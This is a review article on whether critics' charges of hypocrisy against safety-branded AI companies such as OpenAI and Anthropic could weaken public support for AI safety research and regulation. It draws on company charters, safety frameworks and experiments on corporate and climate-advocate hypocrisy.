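# Perceived hypocrisy of safety-branded AI companies and public support for AI safety

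## What safety-branded AI companies promise, and what support for AI safety means

A safety-branded AI company is a developer that presents caution about AI's dangers as part of its identity, or as a reason to trust it. The two best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both warn that the technology they build could do enormous harm, but they also sell it, raise money from investors, lobby governments and revise commitments they made when they were smaller. Critics call this hypocritical. If the public comes to agree, the company's own reputation would obviously suffer. It is less clear whether people would also become more suspicious of other AI companies, of the scientists who study how to make AI safe, or of the case for regulating AI.

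### How safety became a reason to exist

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and hoped to become an institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. An early version of its website gave its mission as building "safe AGI" and spreading the benefits widely. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

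That definition comes from the Charter, a short list of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

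OpenAI has since shortened its mission statement. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the wording year by year and noted that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) connected the removal of the word "safely" with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company.

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. As the blogger Dubach summarises it, their thesis was that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded developers take part, so those developers have to be at the frontier.

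### The case for a careful company at the frontier

"The frontier" means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In its Charter, OpenAI gave a reason for people who think such systems may be catastrophic to build them anyway: a company has to be at the cutting edge to affect how AGI changes society, and "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a longer argument, mostly about research. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, so very capable systems may arrive soon, and nobody yet knows how to make them behave well reliably. Finding out takes experiments, and small models may not be enough, because some of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be dangerous, someone will need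 them to prove it. The field therefore needs an organisation that can afford frontier models and puts safety first. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes the same point briefly, saying that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. On this reasoning, a big contract serves the mission, so an outsider cannot tell from the contract alone whether the company is pursuing its mission or abandoning it. Much of the dispute over hypocrisy comes from this uncertainty.

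Anthropic concedes that safety-motivated work could speed up the spread of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems. Some critics think this concession is too small. In *Anthropic*, a set of published notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objects that *Core views* discusses neither incentives nor how other developers will react to Anthropic's presence. Matuschak expects the founders, funders and staff to all face enormous pressure to accelerate. The second omission matters a great deal because the argument depends on powerful AI "coming regardless", and every strong new competitor makes that a little more likely.

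The incentive problem is worst in the scenario Anthropic calls pessimistic, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. The company says its role would then be to warn of the danger and help stop development, which would mean arguing against its main source of income.

### Alignment research and safety frameworks

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and value. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with chess. A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people overseeing an AI system more competent than themselves would be in the same position. Some of this research develops training methods that make models more honest and less harmful, and some tests whether those methods worked, for instance by examining a model's internal workings.

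The boundary between safety research and ordinary product development is blurry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes chatbots better behaved and also much easier to sell. Safety researchers have argued for years about whether it was safety research, and Anthropic maintains that it was.

A safety framework is a company's published promise of what it will test for, and what it will do, as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. A typical framework names a capability, such as giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and lists the protections the company will put in place once a model has it. The evaluation organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier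 AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and eight of these included conditions for halting the development of a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's framework unilaterally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026.

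These documents now have some legal weight, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. But each developer writes its own, so it has some reason to soften a promise rather than break it later.

### What critics may mean by hypocrisy

Perceived hypocrisy is people's belief that a company claims to be something it is not, whether or not the belief is correct. This wording follows a 2009 definition by the marketing researchers Wagner, Lutz and Weitz. Chen, Hang and colleagues quote that definition in *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, then narrow it. They treat a gap between words and conduct as hypocrisy when people infer that the company never had a genuine motive and used its good works to claim moral credit it had not earned. Under this narrower definition, a company that tried but lacked the means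 is not hypocritical.

*From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction in its model of how audiences judge hypocrisy. In this model, people first ask whether words and deeds differ, and by how much. If they see a gap, they ask why it exists, and they condemn it most when they see it as a claim to an undeserved moral benefit. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Korschun and Troebs) also distinguishes perceptions of hypocrisy that start with deceptive practices from those that start with mere inconsistency.

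Everyday usage is looser. *Timely hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) points out that a hypocrite was once somebody who did what he condemned in others, but people now use "hypocrisy" for almost any mismatch between what an organisation says and what it does.

Safetywashing means making AI work, or an AI company, look safer or more devoted to safety than it is, just as greenwashing means making a business look better for the environment than it is. Safetywashing is something a company does, while perceived hypocrisy is something an audience believes about a company. A company can therefore safetywash for years without being seen as hypocritical, because nobody notices. An honest company can also get a reputation for hypocrisy from a misleading headline.

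Scholars disagree about whether lofty talk is harmful in itself. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson treats hypocrisy as a normal way for organisations to cope with demands they could not all meet at once, with talk in one direction compensating for action in the other. A safety team that reassures the public while product deadlines stay the same would fit his account. Christensen and colleagues reply that talk can also bring action closer to it over time, because a stated ideal gives people something to work towards. A published safety goal could have either effect, and nobody can tell which when it is published.

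When a critic calls an AI company hypocritical, the complaint may be any of four different things.

A complaint of hypocrisy may be about a broken promise, where the company said it would do something under certain conditions but did something else when those conditions arrived. For example, a developer might pledge to let outside experts test every model before release, then release one they haven't tested. Anyone who has the pledge and the release date can check the complaint.

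A company can also weaken a promise before its conditions are met, which does not break it. OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival is an unclear example. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), listed five principles for the company's work in *Our principles*, and that promise was not among them. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June 2026, and Altman wrote that he expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also defended changing one's position as one learns more. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey allow for revision, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. A critic would answer that a promise means little if the company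 can rewrite it as soon as it starts to restrict what the company can do. A change is easier to attribute to learning if the company makes it well before the promise would have required a sacrifice.

A company can be accused of hypocrisy for hiding its motive, even when its words and deeds match. For example, a developer might campaign for strict licensing of AI models in the name of public safety, while its executives mostly want to burden smaller competitors. This meaning of hypocrisy is the closest to Chen and colleagues' definition and the hardest to prove, since outsiders rarely see a motive and have to guess it from who profits. The licensing law might still be a good one, whatever the motive behind it.

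Or the critic may object to a trade-off that the company admits. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic occupies "a peculiar position", building a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history, and call this "a calculated bet". They add that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The critic may think the bet is reckless, or suspiciously convenient for those who profit from it, but the company has not hidden the bet or its drawbacks. The bet counts as hypocrisy under Effron and colleagues' definition only if the audience thinks Anthropic is gaining moral credit that the bet does not deserve.

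Real accusations often mix these. A critic may say that a company admits to a trade-off in order to hide its motive, or that it weakened a promise because it was about to break it.

### Where the damage could fall

"Support for AI safety" covers at least three attitudes: worry about AI's dangers, backing for safety rules, and trust in the people who work on safety. A scandal could push these in different directions, so it helps to ask which ones it damages.

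The damage from perceived hypocrisy may be limited to the company, whose customers, staff and political allies think less of it. It may spread to the industry if people decide that all AI companies' promises are worthless. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some close observers drew that conclusion from Anthropic's 2026 revision of the policy. The damage may also reach alignment research, if people start to see the field as marketing, and support for safety rules, if voters or legislators come to think that the warnings of danger were a sales pitch. Researchers call it spillover when one organisation's conduct changes attitudes to other organisations or to a cause. The opposite is a contrast effect, in which rivals look better because one organisation looks bad.

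Damage at one level need not mean damage at the next. In an invented example, a nurse named Ruth uses a chatbot from a company called Lodestar because it promised that outside experts would test every model. Then she reads that Lodestar skipped the tests to beat a competitor to market. She stops trusting Lodestar and reasons that if the careful company behaves like this, the others must be worse. When Lodestar's alignment researchers publish a study showing that the new model is honest, she assumes they found what their employer wanted. But when her representative later proposes a law requiring outside testing, she writes to support it. A year earlier she would have thought the law unnecessary, because she believed Lodestar was already doing the tests.

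Ruth has lost trust at three levels, and she wants stricter rules because of it. Her reasoning holds because she still thinks AI is dangerous. Her brother reads the same article and decides that the talk of danger was always advertising, so he sees nothing for the law to prevent. Both would give the same answer in a survey that covered only trust in AI companies.

So no single kind of evidence settles the matter. In experiments on corporate hypocrisy, researchers show people descriptions of a firm's words and conduct, and the results are mainly evidence about how people see the company. Experiments on advocates who don't follow their own advice are more relevant to support for alignment research and regulation, because they can measure support for the cause as well as opinions of the advocate. Scandals in other fields can show whether rivals lost or gained and whether stricter laws followed,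 though a charity or a carmaker may be a poor comparison for an AI developer.

Opinion polls cover the AI industry and its regulation directly. Pollsters already find low trust in AI companies, and polls can show that it exists alongside a wish for regulation, but an ordinary poll cannot show that one causes the other. A survey experiment can show cause because researchers randomly give respondents different texts and can attribute differences in the answers to those texts. Episodes at AI companies have the right subject and real stakes, but many other things happen in the same weeks, and the quickest available measures, such as app downloads and cancelled subscriptions, concern only the company.

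## Experiments on when people call a company a hypocrite

People usually judge a wrong more harshly if the wrongdoer has spoken against it. This is odd, because if two students cheat equally and only one believes cheating is wrong, that student has the better opinions.

People may dislike hypocrites for their inconsistency, for a possible lack of self-control, or for doing what they know to be wrong, which could be worse than doing it in ignorance. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, proposed another explanation, the false-signalling theory. When somebody condemns a wrong, listeners infer that the speaker does not commit it. A hypocrite therefore gets a reputation for decency without behaving decently, and people dislike hypocrites because they feel deceived.

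### Testing the false-signalling theory

The theory depends on condemnation carrying that implication, so Jordan and colleagues tested this first. They gave 619 people four short stories, about an athlete on performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheating in a take-home exam, an employee missing a deadline and a hiking-club member having an affair. In some versions the character participants later rated condemned the behaviour, and in others someone else did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, condemning the behaviour improved a character's ratings only when participants did not know how that character actually behaved and so relied on the condemnation instead.

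In the second experiment, characters gained more by condemning a wrong than by stating that they did not commit it. The third experiment compared ways of deceiving people about everyday misdeeds such as downloading music illegally. Hypocrites, who had condemned the misdeed, got an average rating of about 32 on a sliding scale. Liars, who had denied doing it, got 36, and people who had said nothing got 45. Most of the penalty was therefore for the deception itself. The extra penalty for deceiving people by moralising was so small that it could easily go undetected in an experiment of ordinary size.

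The fourth experiment is the most informative because it separates deception from the other explanations. Its characters condemned something, did it anyway, and admitted that they sometimes did it. These "honest hypocrites" are as inconsistent, weak-willed and aware of doing wrong as ordinary ones, yet participants rated them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The last experiment tested whether confessing simply makes people likeable by having the hypocrites confess to a different wrong of similar seriousness. Participants did not forgive them, so an admission helped only when it corrected the false impression.

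*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, a 2025 philosophy article, builds on these findings and proposes that a society needs reliable moral talk, and that objecting to hypocrites helps keep it reliable. Such talk matters most when listeners cannot observe the speaker's conduct, and the public usually cannot observe an AI company's.

But not every charge of hypocrisy involves deception. In *Hypocrisy*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose asked people which kinds of behaviour count as hypocritical. Effron and colleagues report that 75% of students in that research called a tattooed mother hypocritical for forbidding her daughter to get a tattoo. The daughter can see the tattoo, and nobody doubts that the mother means what she says. Effron and colleagues define hypocrisy as claiming an undeserved moral benefit. This fits the case better than false signalling does, because one such benefit is the right to tell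 other people what to do.

Other evidence suggests that stating a strict standard can benefit even speakers who break it. *Being Dishonest About Dishonesty* (2021) reports five experiments with 3,080 participants. Some characters declared that lying is never acceptable and then lied, while others said that lying is sometimes acceptable and behaved accordingly. Participants rewarded the first group more. They noticed the hypocrisy, but they also took the strict statement as evidence of good character. Jordan and colleagues had compared hypocrites with people who kept quiet, whereas these experiments compared them with people who openly held a lax standard. People may judge a lapse more harshly when the speaker has moralized than when the speaker has kept quiet, but still prefer the moralizer to someone who admits to low standards.

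### When people let inconsistency pass

Effron and colleagues collected experiments on what makes an audience excuse a gap between words and deeds. The reaction depends heavily on how clear the wrongdoing is. A good record seems to protect people in doubtful cases but count against them in blatant ones. In one experiment, a white executive promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. If he privately gave a racist reason, a history of championing racial equality made him look more hypocritical. If he said that the two weakest performers happened to be Black, the same history made participants condemn him less.

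The reasons a person gave for the original position also matter. Participants in another experiment read about a political leader who first opposed gay marriage and later supported it. They judged him more hypocritical if he had opposed it out of respect for tradition than if he had wanted to avoid the cost of changing government systems. This held even for participants who approved of his change of mind. People are also more forgiving of someone who preaches against a misdeed after suffering for having committed it. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found in 2009 that a company looks worse if its good policy came before the misconduct than if it came afterwards.

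Judgments of hypocrisy depend partly on who is judging. Effron and colleagues discuss William Bennett, a former US education secretary and the editor of *The Book of Virtues*, who gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics said he preached virtue while practising vice, and his defenders pointed out that he had never spoken against gambling. Both descriptions were accurate, but the critics described what he had preached more broadly. Effron and colleagues suggest that people choose the broad or narrow description depending on which supports the conclusion they want. Judgments also vary by culture, as American, Japanese and Indonesian participants all condemned an employee who broke his own stated principles, but the Americans condemned him more harshly.

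Nearly all of this research concerns individuals. Effron and colleagues argue that it also applies to organisations because people tend to treat organisations as if they had minds and intentions. They also cite some stock market evidence from US companies that had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them to executives on an earlier, more profitable date. Share prices fell further at companies that had previously advertised initiatives on good corporate governance than at companies whose good works were in other areas. Investors may have been reacting to the hypocrisy, or they may have decided that the companies' other statements about governance were unreliable too.

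### Companies whose conduct contradicts their reports

*Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (Lewin and Warren, 2024) reports the most direct experiments on companies. CSR stands for corporate social responsibility, the good works that companies describe in their annual reports. Lewin and Warren tested whether people distinguish a company that falls short of its goals from one that seems to have had other motives all along.

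The researchers first asked 338 students to compare two situations. In both, a news organisation reported that an invented firm called Nova was doing worse on its carbon footprint, human rights and community investment. Nova itself reported progress in one situation and decline in the other. The students leaned towards the situation in which Nova admitted the decline, with an average of 5.01 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference.

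The second study used a real company and 300 Americans. Everyone saw part of the sustainability report of Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery. Half also read an article reporting that Caterpillar had spent over $16 million on lobbying and almost $1 million on political contributions, mainly to block action on climate change. On a seven-point scale of perceived hypocrisy, those who read the article rated Caterpillar 5.27 and the rest rated it 3.03. Participants could also reply to a cheerful tweet from the company. Reading the article multiplied the odds that they would accuse it of hypocrisy by an estimated 162, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 13 to nearly 2,000 based on its standard error.

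The study cannot separate the reaction to hypocrisy from the reaction to the lobbying itself, because the comparison group read no bad news of any kind. *Collective Irresponsibility*, a 2025 survey experiment on climate lobbying, suggests that lobbying alone can have a large effect. In the experiment, 3,638 people in Germany, Italy, France and the Netherlands chose between flights on two airlines. Some had first read that one airline lobbied against a jet fuel tax and stricter emissions trading, which raised the share choosing the other airline by 28 percentage points. Even when the other airline's ticket cost €30 more, the share choosing it rose from about 6% to about 30%. The texts never mentioned any green promises by the lobbying airline, so participants were not reacting to a broken promise.

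Lewin and Warren's third study is probably a better guide to the effect of inconsistency alone than the Caterpillar result. They varied whether Nova's own report was good or bad, and whether *Forbes* magazine praised the firm, criticised it or did not mention it. Then they compared people who had received conflicting information with those who had not. The gap in perceived hypocrisy was smaller, at about half a point (4.34 against 3.81). However, the conflicting group included people who had seen Nova criticise itself while *Forbes* praised it, which few people would call hypocrisy. Only 185 of the 261 participants gave usable answers. Lewin and Warren also write that conflicting information made accusations 43 times more likely, but the coefficient they report corresponds to about seven times.

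The next two studies tested how perceived hypocrisy affects people's willingness to invest in, work for or buy from a company. In one, 107 people, mostly in Britain, saw graphs in which Nova reported steady improvement, and about half then saw independent figures showing decline. Lewin and Warren estimate that the resulting perception of hypocrisy reduced the share of retirement savings people would invest in Nova by about 8 percentage points and their interest in working there by 1.4 points out of seven. In the other study, 156 people in Britain read about an invented machinery maker, Antrapod, and half learned that it had paid to block climate action. This information raised perceived hypocrisy by 1.31 points, which in turn lowered willingness to buy from Antrapod by 0.92 points.

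Lewin and Warren conclude that people punish the hypocrisy and not simply the bad news. They base this on mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. But they measured perceived hypocrisy rather than varying it, and one of their questions was whether the company keeps its promises. People who had come to dislike a company for any reason might well answer no.

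### Why a trusted company has more to lose

The last of the six studies is the most relevant to companies that rely on their good reputation. Lewin and Warren told 450 people, nearly all in Britain, about one of two real companies. Clorox, which makes bleach and other household products, had ranked first in a poll on the reputations of 100 American companies, and Monsanto, which made pesticides and genetically modified seeds, had ranked 98th. Everyone saw the same graphs of improving social performance. A third of participants then read that *Forbes* had put the company on a list of the most socially irresponsible in America because it had spent over $3 million fighting carbon rules. Another third read that it was on the list because it had made no progress towards its goals, and the rest read nothing more.

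News of the lobbying raised perceived hypocrisy by 1.27 points for Clorox and 0.52 for Monsanto, and news of the missed goals raised it by 1.30 and 0.62. The increase was about twice as large for Clorox, the respected company, although Lewin and Warren had predicted the reverse. They suggest that people may believe a credible firm's reports and disregard those of a firm they distrust. This fits the false-signalling theory well, because people who never believed a company's claims were not deceived by them.

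Clorox's reputation fell further, but from a higher starting point, so the result does not mean that it ended up with the worse reputation. The study also had only one company of each kind, and the two differ in much besides credibility. Lewin and Warren discuss a contrary finding by Ioannou and colleagues, who used large datasets on US companies and found that a strong reputation weakened the effect of greenwashing on customer satisfaction. But the reputation in that research was for capability, whereas Lewin and Warren chose their firms from a poll that covered ethics and citizenship. It seems plausible that a reputation for good products protects a company, while one for good character exposes it to more damage. But competence may not always protect. Dong et al. (2021) found that moral outrage at hypocrites depends on how competent they seem, even when the competence has nothing to do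 with the misdeed. They call this the "Calculating Hypocrites Effect".

Lewin and Warren found no significant difference between poor results and bad motives. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both versions of the text included the damning *Forbes* list, which may have masked any effect of the different reasons given for it. The version about missed goals also gave no indication that the company had tried to meet them. A company that tried hard, failed and explained why might get a milder response, but none of the six studies tested that.

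### Hiding AI use and boasting of it

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, ran an experiment in which the false claims were about AI itself. They asked 401 Americans to imagine choosing a health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. A few months later the customer fell ill, the insurer paid less than expected, and the customer learned whether it had used AI to calculate the coverage. Participants then rated the insurer from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), with these average results:

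| | AI calculated the coverage | AI did not calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer had claimed to use AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.44 (false boast) |
| Insurer had claimed not to use AI | 2.12 (false denial) | 3.39 (honest) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each lying insurer with the honest insurer that had made the same claim. On this comparison, falsely denying the use of AI lowered attitudes by 1.27 points, almost a full standard deviation, while falsely boasting of it made practically no difference. Participants' sense of betrayal and their willingness to renew the policy followed the same pattern. One explanation Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla offer is that people have got used to companies exaggerating their use of AI, whereas hiding it suggests that something is wrong.

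But this comparison changes the company's conduct as well as its honesty. The insurer that falsely denied using AI had let an AI decide how much a sick customer would get, and the honest one had not. Holding conduct constant reverses the order. Among insurers that used AI, the one that denied it scored 0.37 points lower than the one that admitted it. Among insurers that did not use AI, the one that falsely boasted of using it scored 0.95 points lower than the one that told the truth. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dishonesty, because participants seem to have disliked AI in health insurance whether the company used it or only claimed to. Still, the insurer that concealed this disliked practice scored lowest of the four.

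Boasting about using AI seems harmless, but this should not reassure an AI developer that exaggerates its safety work. Claiming to use AI is not a claim to virtue, so it earns a company little moral credit for people to resent. Falsely claiming to have tested a dangerous model thoroughly would be much closer to what Jordan and colleagues studied.

### What this predicts for a safety-branded company

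When OpenAI or Anthropic warns that careless AI development could be catastrophic, listeners will probably infer that the company is careful. If it then rushes out a model, they will probably judge it more harshly than a rival that did the same but never emphasized safety. The results for Clorox and Monsanto support this prediction, but they don't rule out that the safety-branded company would still have the better reputation.

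Admitting the compromise beforehand should help. Anthropic's description of its strategy as "a calculated bet" resembles the confession of an honest hypocrite. But in the fifth experiment by Jordan and colleagues, confessing to one thing did not excuse another, so a general statement about commercial pressure would do little for a company that had hidden a particular contract. An admission also works only on people who have heard it. Every participant in those experiments read the confession, while most of the public will never read *Claude's Constitution*. Like the tattooed mother, a company that openly builds frontier AI while urging others to be careful deceives nobody, but many people would still call it a hypocrite.

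How a company justifies its promises should matter too. OpenAI's Charter described a primary duty to humanity, and a retreat from a duty is likely to look worse than a retreat from something the company had presented as sensible engineering practice. Lewin and Warren mention a similar finding by Hafenbrädl and Waeger, that people see more hypocrisy when a firm gives moral reasons for its good works than when it gives business reasons. Vague promises carry a different risk, because critics of a company that has promised "safety" can count a military contract or a political donation as a betrayal, much as Bennett's critics did with his gambling. They have less basis for doing so if the company has only promised to run certain tests. The company's supporters may give it the benefit of the doubt for as long as the facts stay ambiguous.

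A company could also avoid much of the blame by leaving unpopular lobbying to a trade association. In *Collective Irresponsibility*, people who read only that the airlines' association had lobbied against climate rules chose between the two airlines almost exactly as before. But they rated both airlines' flights about half a point less attractive on a scale from 0 to 10, so a little of the blame spread to the airlines even though the text had not accused them.

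The size of these effects for a real AI company is hard to guess. An invented firm like Nova has no customers who rely on it and no history that people remember, and it cannot answer the accusation. Participants read its promise and the contradiction within minutes of each other, whereas somebody who reads about an AI company's contract may never have seen the promise it supposedly breaks. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often people notice a contradiction. They could also understate the damage once people do notice, because participants read a single text rather than months of news coverage. Lewin and Warren acknowledge that people on social media hear from many sources at once, not just two. Straight after reading, participants also reported what they would buy or post, which may differ from what they would do a month later.

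Lewin and Warren asked participants only about the accused company. They did not ask what participants now thought of Caterpillar's competitors, environmentalists, or laws to limit carbon emissions.

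## Experiments on whether a hypocritical advocate weakens support for the cause

A person can think a campaigner is a fraud and still agree with the campaign. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from research on climate change, where charges of hypocrisy are common. Critics attack climate scientists for flying to conferences, and politicians for supporting oil companies while urging everyone else to burn less fuel. Several researchers have shown such charges to some participants but not others, then measured opinions of both the hypocrite and the cause.

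### A climate researcher with a large house

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, tested whether a speaker's private conduct changes support for the policy he recommends. In May 2017 they recruited 3,646 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher, who told the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. He then recommended one of six public policies, depending on the version of the talk: a carbon tax, regulation of carbon dioxide, more nuclear power, a stable human population, more renewable energy or better public transport.

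At the end of the talk, somebody asked the researcher how much energy he used at home. In half the versions, he had a modest house with a low energy bill, bought green electricity and owned efficient appliances. In the other half, he had a large house with a high bill and did not buy green electricity or own efficient appliances. Combining the six policies with the two answers made twelve versions, and about 300 people read each.

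Participants first rated their support for the policy on a five-point scale. Later they agreed or disagreed with six statements about the researcher, and Attari and colleagues combined their answers into a credibility score from -1 to +1. The researcher with the modest house scored +0.51, and the one with the large house scored +0.07. Support differed by about 0.2 points for five of the six policies and by 0.07 for renewable energy. As a share of each scale's full range, the difference was 22% for credibility and about 5% for policy support.

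The credibility result partly follows from how Attari and colleagues measured credibility. One of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and any attentive reader of the large-house version had to disagree with that, whatever they thought of his science.

The policy result has a different problem. Every participant who heard the talk also heard about the researcher's house, so some of the 0.2-point difference may be a bonus for the frugal researcher rather than a penalty for the extravagant one. Attari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kraft-Todd and others, which found that people promoting solar panels were far more persuasive if they had installed panels themselves.

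Renewable energy may not be a real exception. Attari and colleagues report a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of about 0.07 points for each gap, so the true gap for renewable energy could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.2. That range includes the figure for the other policies. Renewable energy was also the most popular of the six policies, and people who strongly support a policy may not need a researcher to recommend it.

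Attari and colleagues think the danger to advocates is serious because policy support was closely related to credibility. Of the 34 participants who found the carbon-tax researcher least credible, 26 opposed the tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. But they randomised only the description of the researcher's house, not how credible participants found him. People who already dislike carbon taxes will probably distrust a researcher who recommends one, so much of this relationship may come from opinions of the policy affecting opinions of the researcher. The 0.2-point gap is therefore a better measure of the effect of hypocrisy.

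Hypocrisy seems to undermine personal advice more than policy proposals. In a 2016 experiment, the same researchers found that a speaker's high energy use greatly reduced the audience's intention to save energy. This makes sense, because speakers who ignore their own tips give listeners a reason to think the tips are tiresome or pointless. A speaker's energy use is much weaker evidence about whether a carbon tax would work. It could even count in favour of the tax, since it shows that someone who fully understands the problem will not cut their energy use voluntarily.

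The participants were also unusually liberal for Americans, with about 40% calling themselves liberal or extremely liberal and only 14% conservative or extremely conservative. Average support never fell below neutral for any policy, even in the large-house versions. An audience more doubtful of climate policy might have reacted differently.

After the talk, Attari and colleagues also asked participants whether climate researchers in general ought to influence policy. Lower agreement among those who had read about the large house would have suggested spillover from one scientist to the rest. Attari and colleagues used the answers to help predict credibility, policy support and intentions to save energy, but did not report whether reading about the house had changed the answers.

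### Politicians, private jets and donations

Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal*, compared hypocrites with people who did the same harm but had never preached against it. This isolates the effect of hypocrisy better than a comparison with a model citizen. Their two experiments had 962 usable participants, all in the United States.

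The 256 people in the first experiment read four short stories. In one, Sofia drove her car every day for a month. Half the participants also read that she had told her coworkers to give up their cars and cycle, while the others read that she lived in a city apartment. Everyone then rated the characters' behaviour from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating across the four stories was 2.53 for hypocrites and 4.44 for the other characters.

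In the second experiment, 706 people read mock social media posts about politicians who had done things like promoting the fossil fuel industry. Some had also called for climate-friendly behaviour, while the rest had talked about unrelated goals. The hypocritical politicians again scored lower, at 2.83 against 3.49, though the gap was about a third as large as it had been for private individuals. Participants also felt more anger, worry and frustration when reading about hypocrisy.

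Niella and colleagues then asked all participants to divide an imaginary $100 among three charities: the environmental group Clean Air Task Force; the CO2 Coalition, which the researchers describe as denying climate change; and Goodwill, whose work is unrelated to the climate. To make people take the task seriously, they promised to carry out one randomly chosen participant's donation for real. Participants who had read about hypocrites gave almost the same amount to environmental causes as those who had read about ordinary wrongdoers.

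This is the only result here that involves money, and it is moderately reassuring for advocates. But the politicians had no connection with the charities, so donors had no particular reason to punish the charities for the politicians' behavior. All participants had read about a politician harming the environment, so the experiment cannot show whether such news changes donations compared with no news. Niella and colleagues also asked about support for climate policies after showing the posts, but they used the answers to divide participants into supporters and opponents and did not test whether hypocrisy had changed the answers.

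Niella and colleagues found that the extra penalty for hypocrisy was largest among people who opposed climate policies and shrank as support rose. They suggest that supporters care about what people do, not what they say, while opponents can use a hypocrite to justify doing nothing themselves. In a later version, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, they explain that the opposite result was also plausible because groups sometimes punish their own deviant members most severely.

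Another explanation is that people who favour petrol taxes probably disapproved of Sofia's driving already, so her lecture to her coworkers could not lower their rating of her much further. People who see nothing wrong with driving had no complaint about her until the lecture. On either explanation, the people who minded the hypocrisy most had the least support for climate policy to lose. Niella and colleagues warn that accusations of hypocrisy may harden these people's resistance, which could well be true, but they did not measure it.

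### When the accused company is the one facing new rules

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, studied how support for regulation changes when people learn that the businesses facing it have exaggerated their good works. These businesses are the targets of the regulation, as supermarkets are of a law against plastic packaging, whereas climate researchers are not the targets of a carbon tax.

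Kolcava starts from a model of how people decide whether they want more rules:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

R is the public's demand for additional government policy. L is how much people think companies are already doing voluntarily. P is how much good they think a further government measure would do, and M is how much they think further improvements would cost companies. R rises with P and falls with M.

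Suppose people believe that supermarkets have already got rid of most needless packaging. They will expect a new law to achieve little, so P is low. They will also expect the remaining packaging to be the hardest to replace, so M is high. Both beliefs reduce the demand for a law. In calculus terms,

dR/dL = (∂R/∂P)(dP/dL) + (∂R/∂M)(dM/dL),

where each product multiplies a positive number by a negative one, so the whole sum is negative. If an accusation of greenwashing convinces people that companies are doing less than they thought, L falls and demand for rules should rise.

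People can rarely check what a company's environmental programme achieves. Kolcava therefore expects them to ask instead whether protecting the environment suits the company's financial interests, and to doubt the company's sincerity if it doesn't.

To test the model, Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. About half read about disposable plastic in shops and the rest about emissions from cars. A third of each group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another third read about the industry's voluntary promises, such as retailers' pledge to cut at least 12,000 tonnes of plastic packaging. The final third read the same promises followed by a mock magazine article attacking them. The article about cars reported that dealers were advertising electric models while sales of four-wheel-drive cars boomed and emissions from new cars rose. Both articles warned that companies'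 green claims are frequently "a bold lie".

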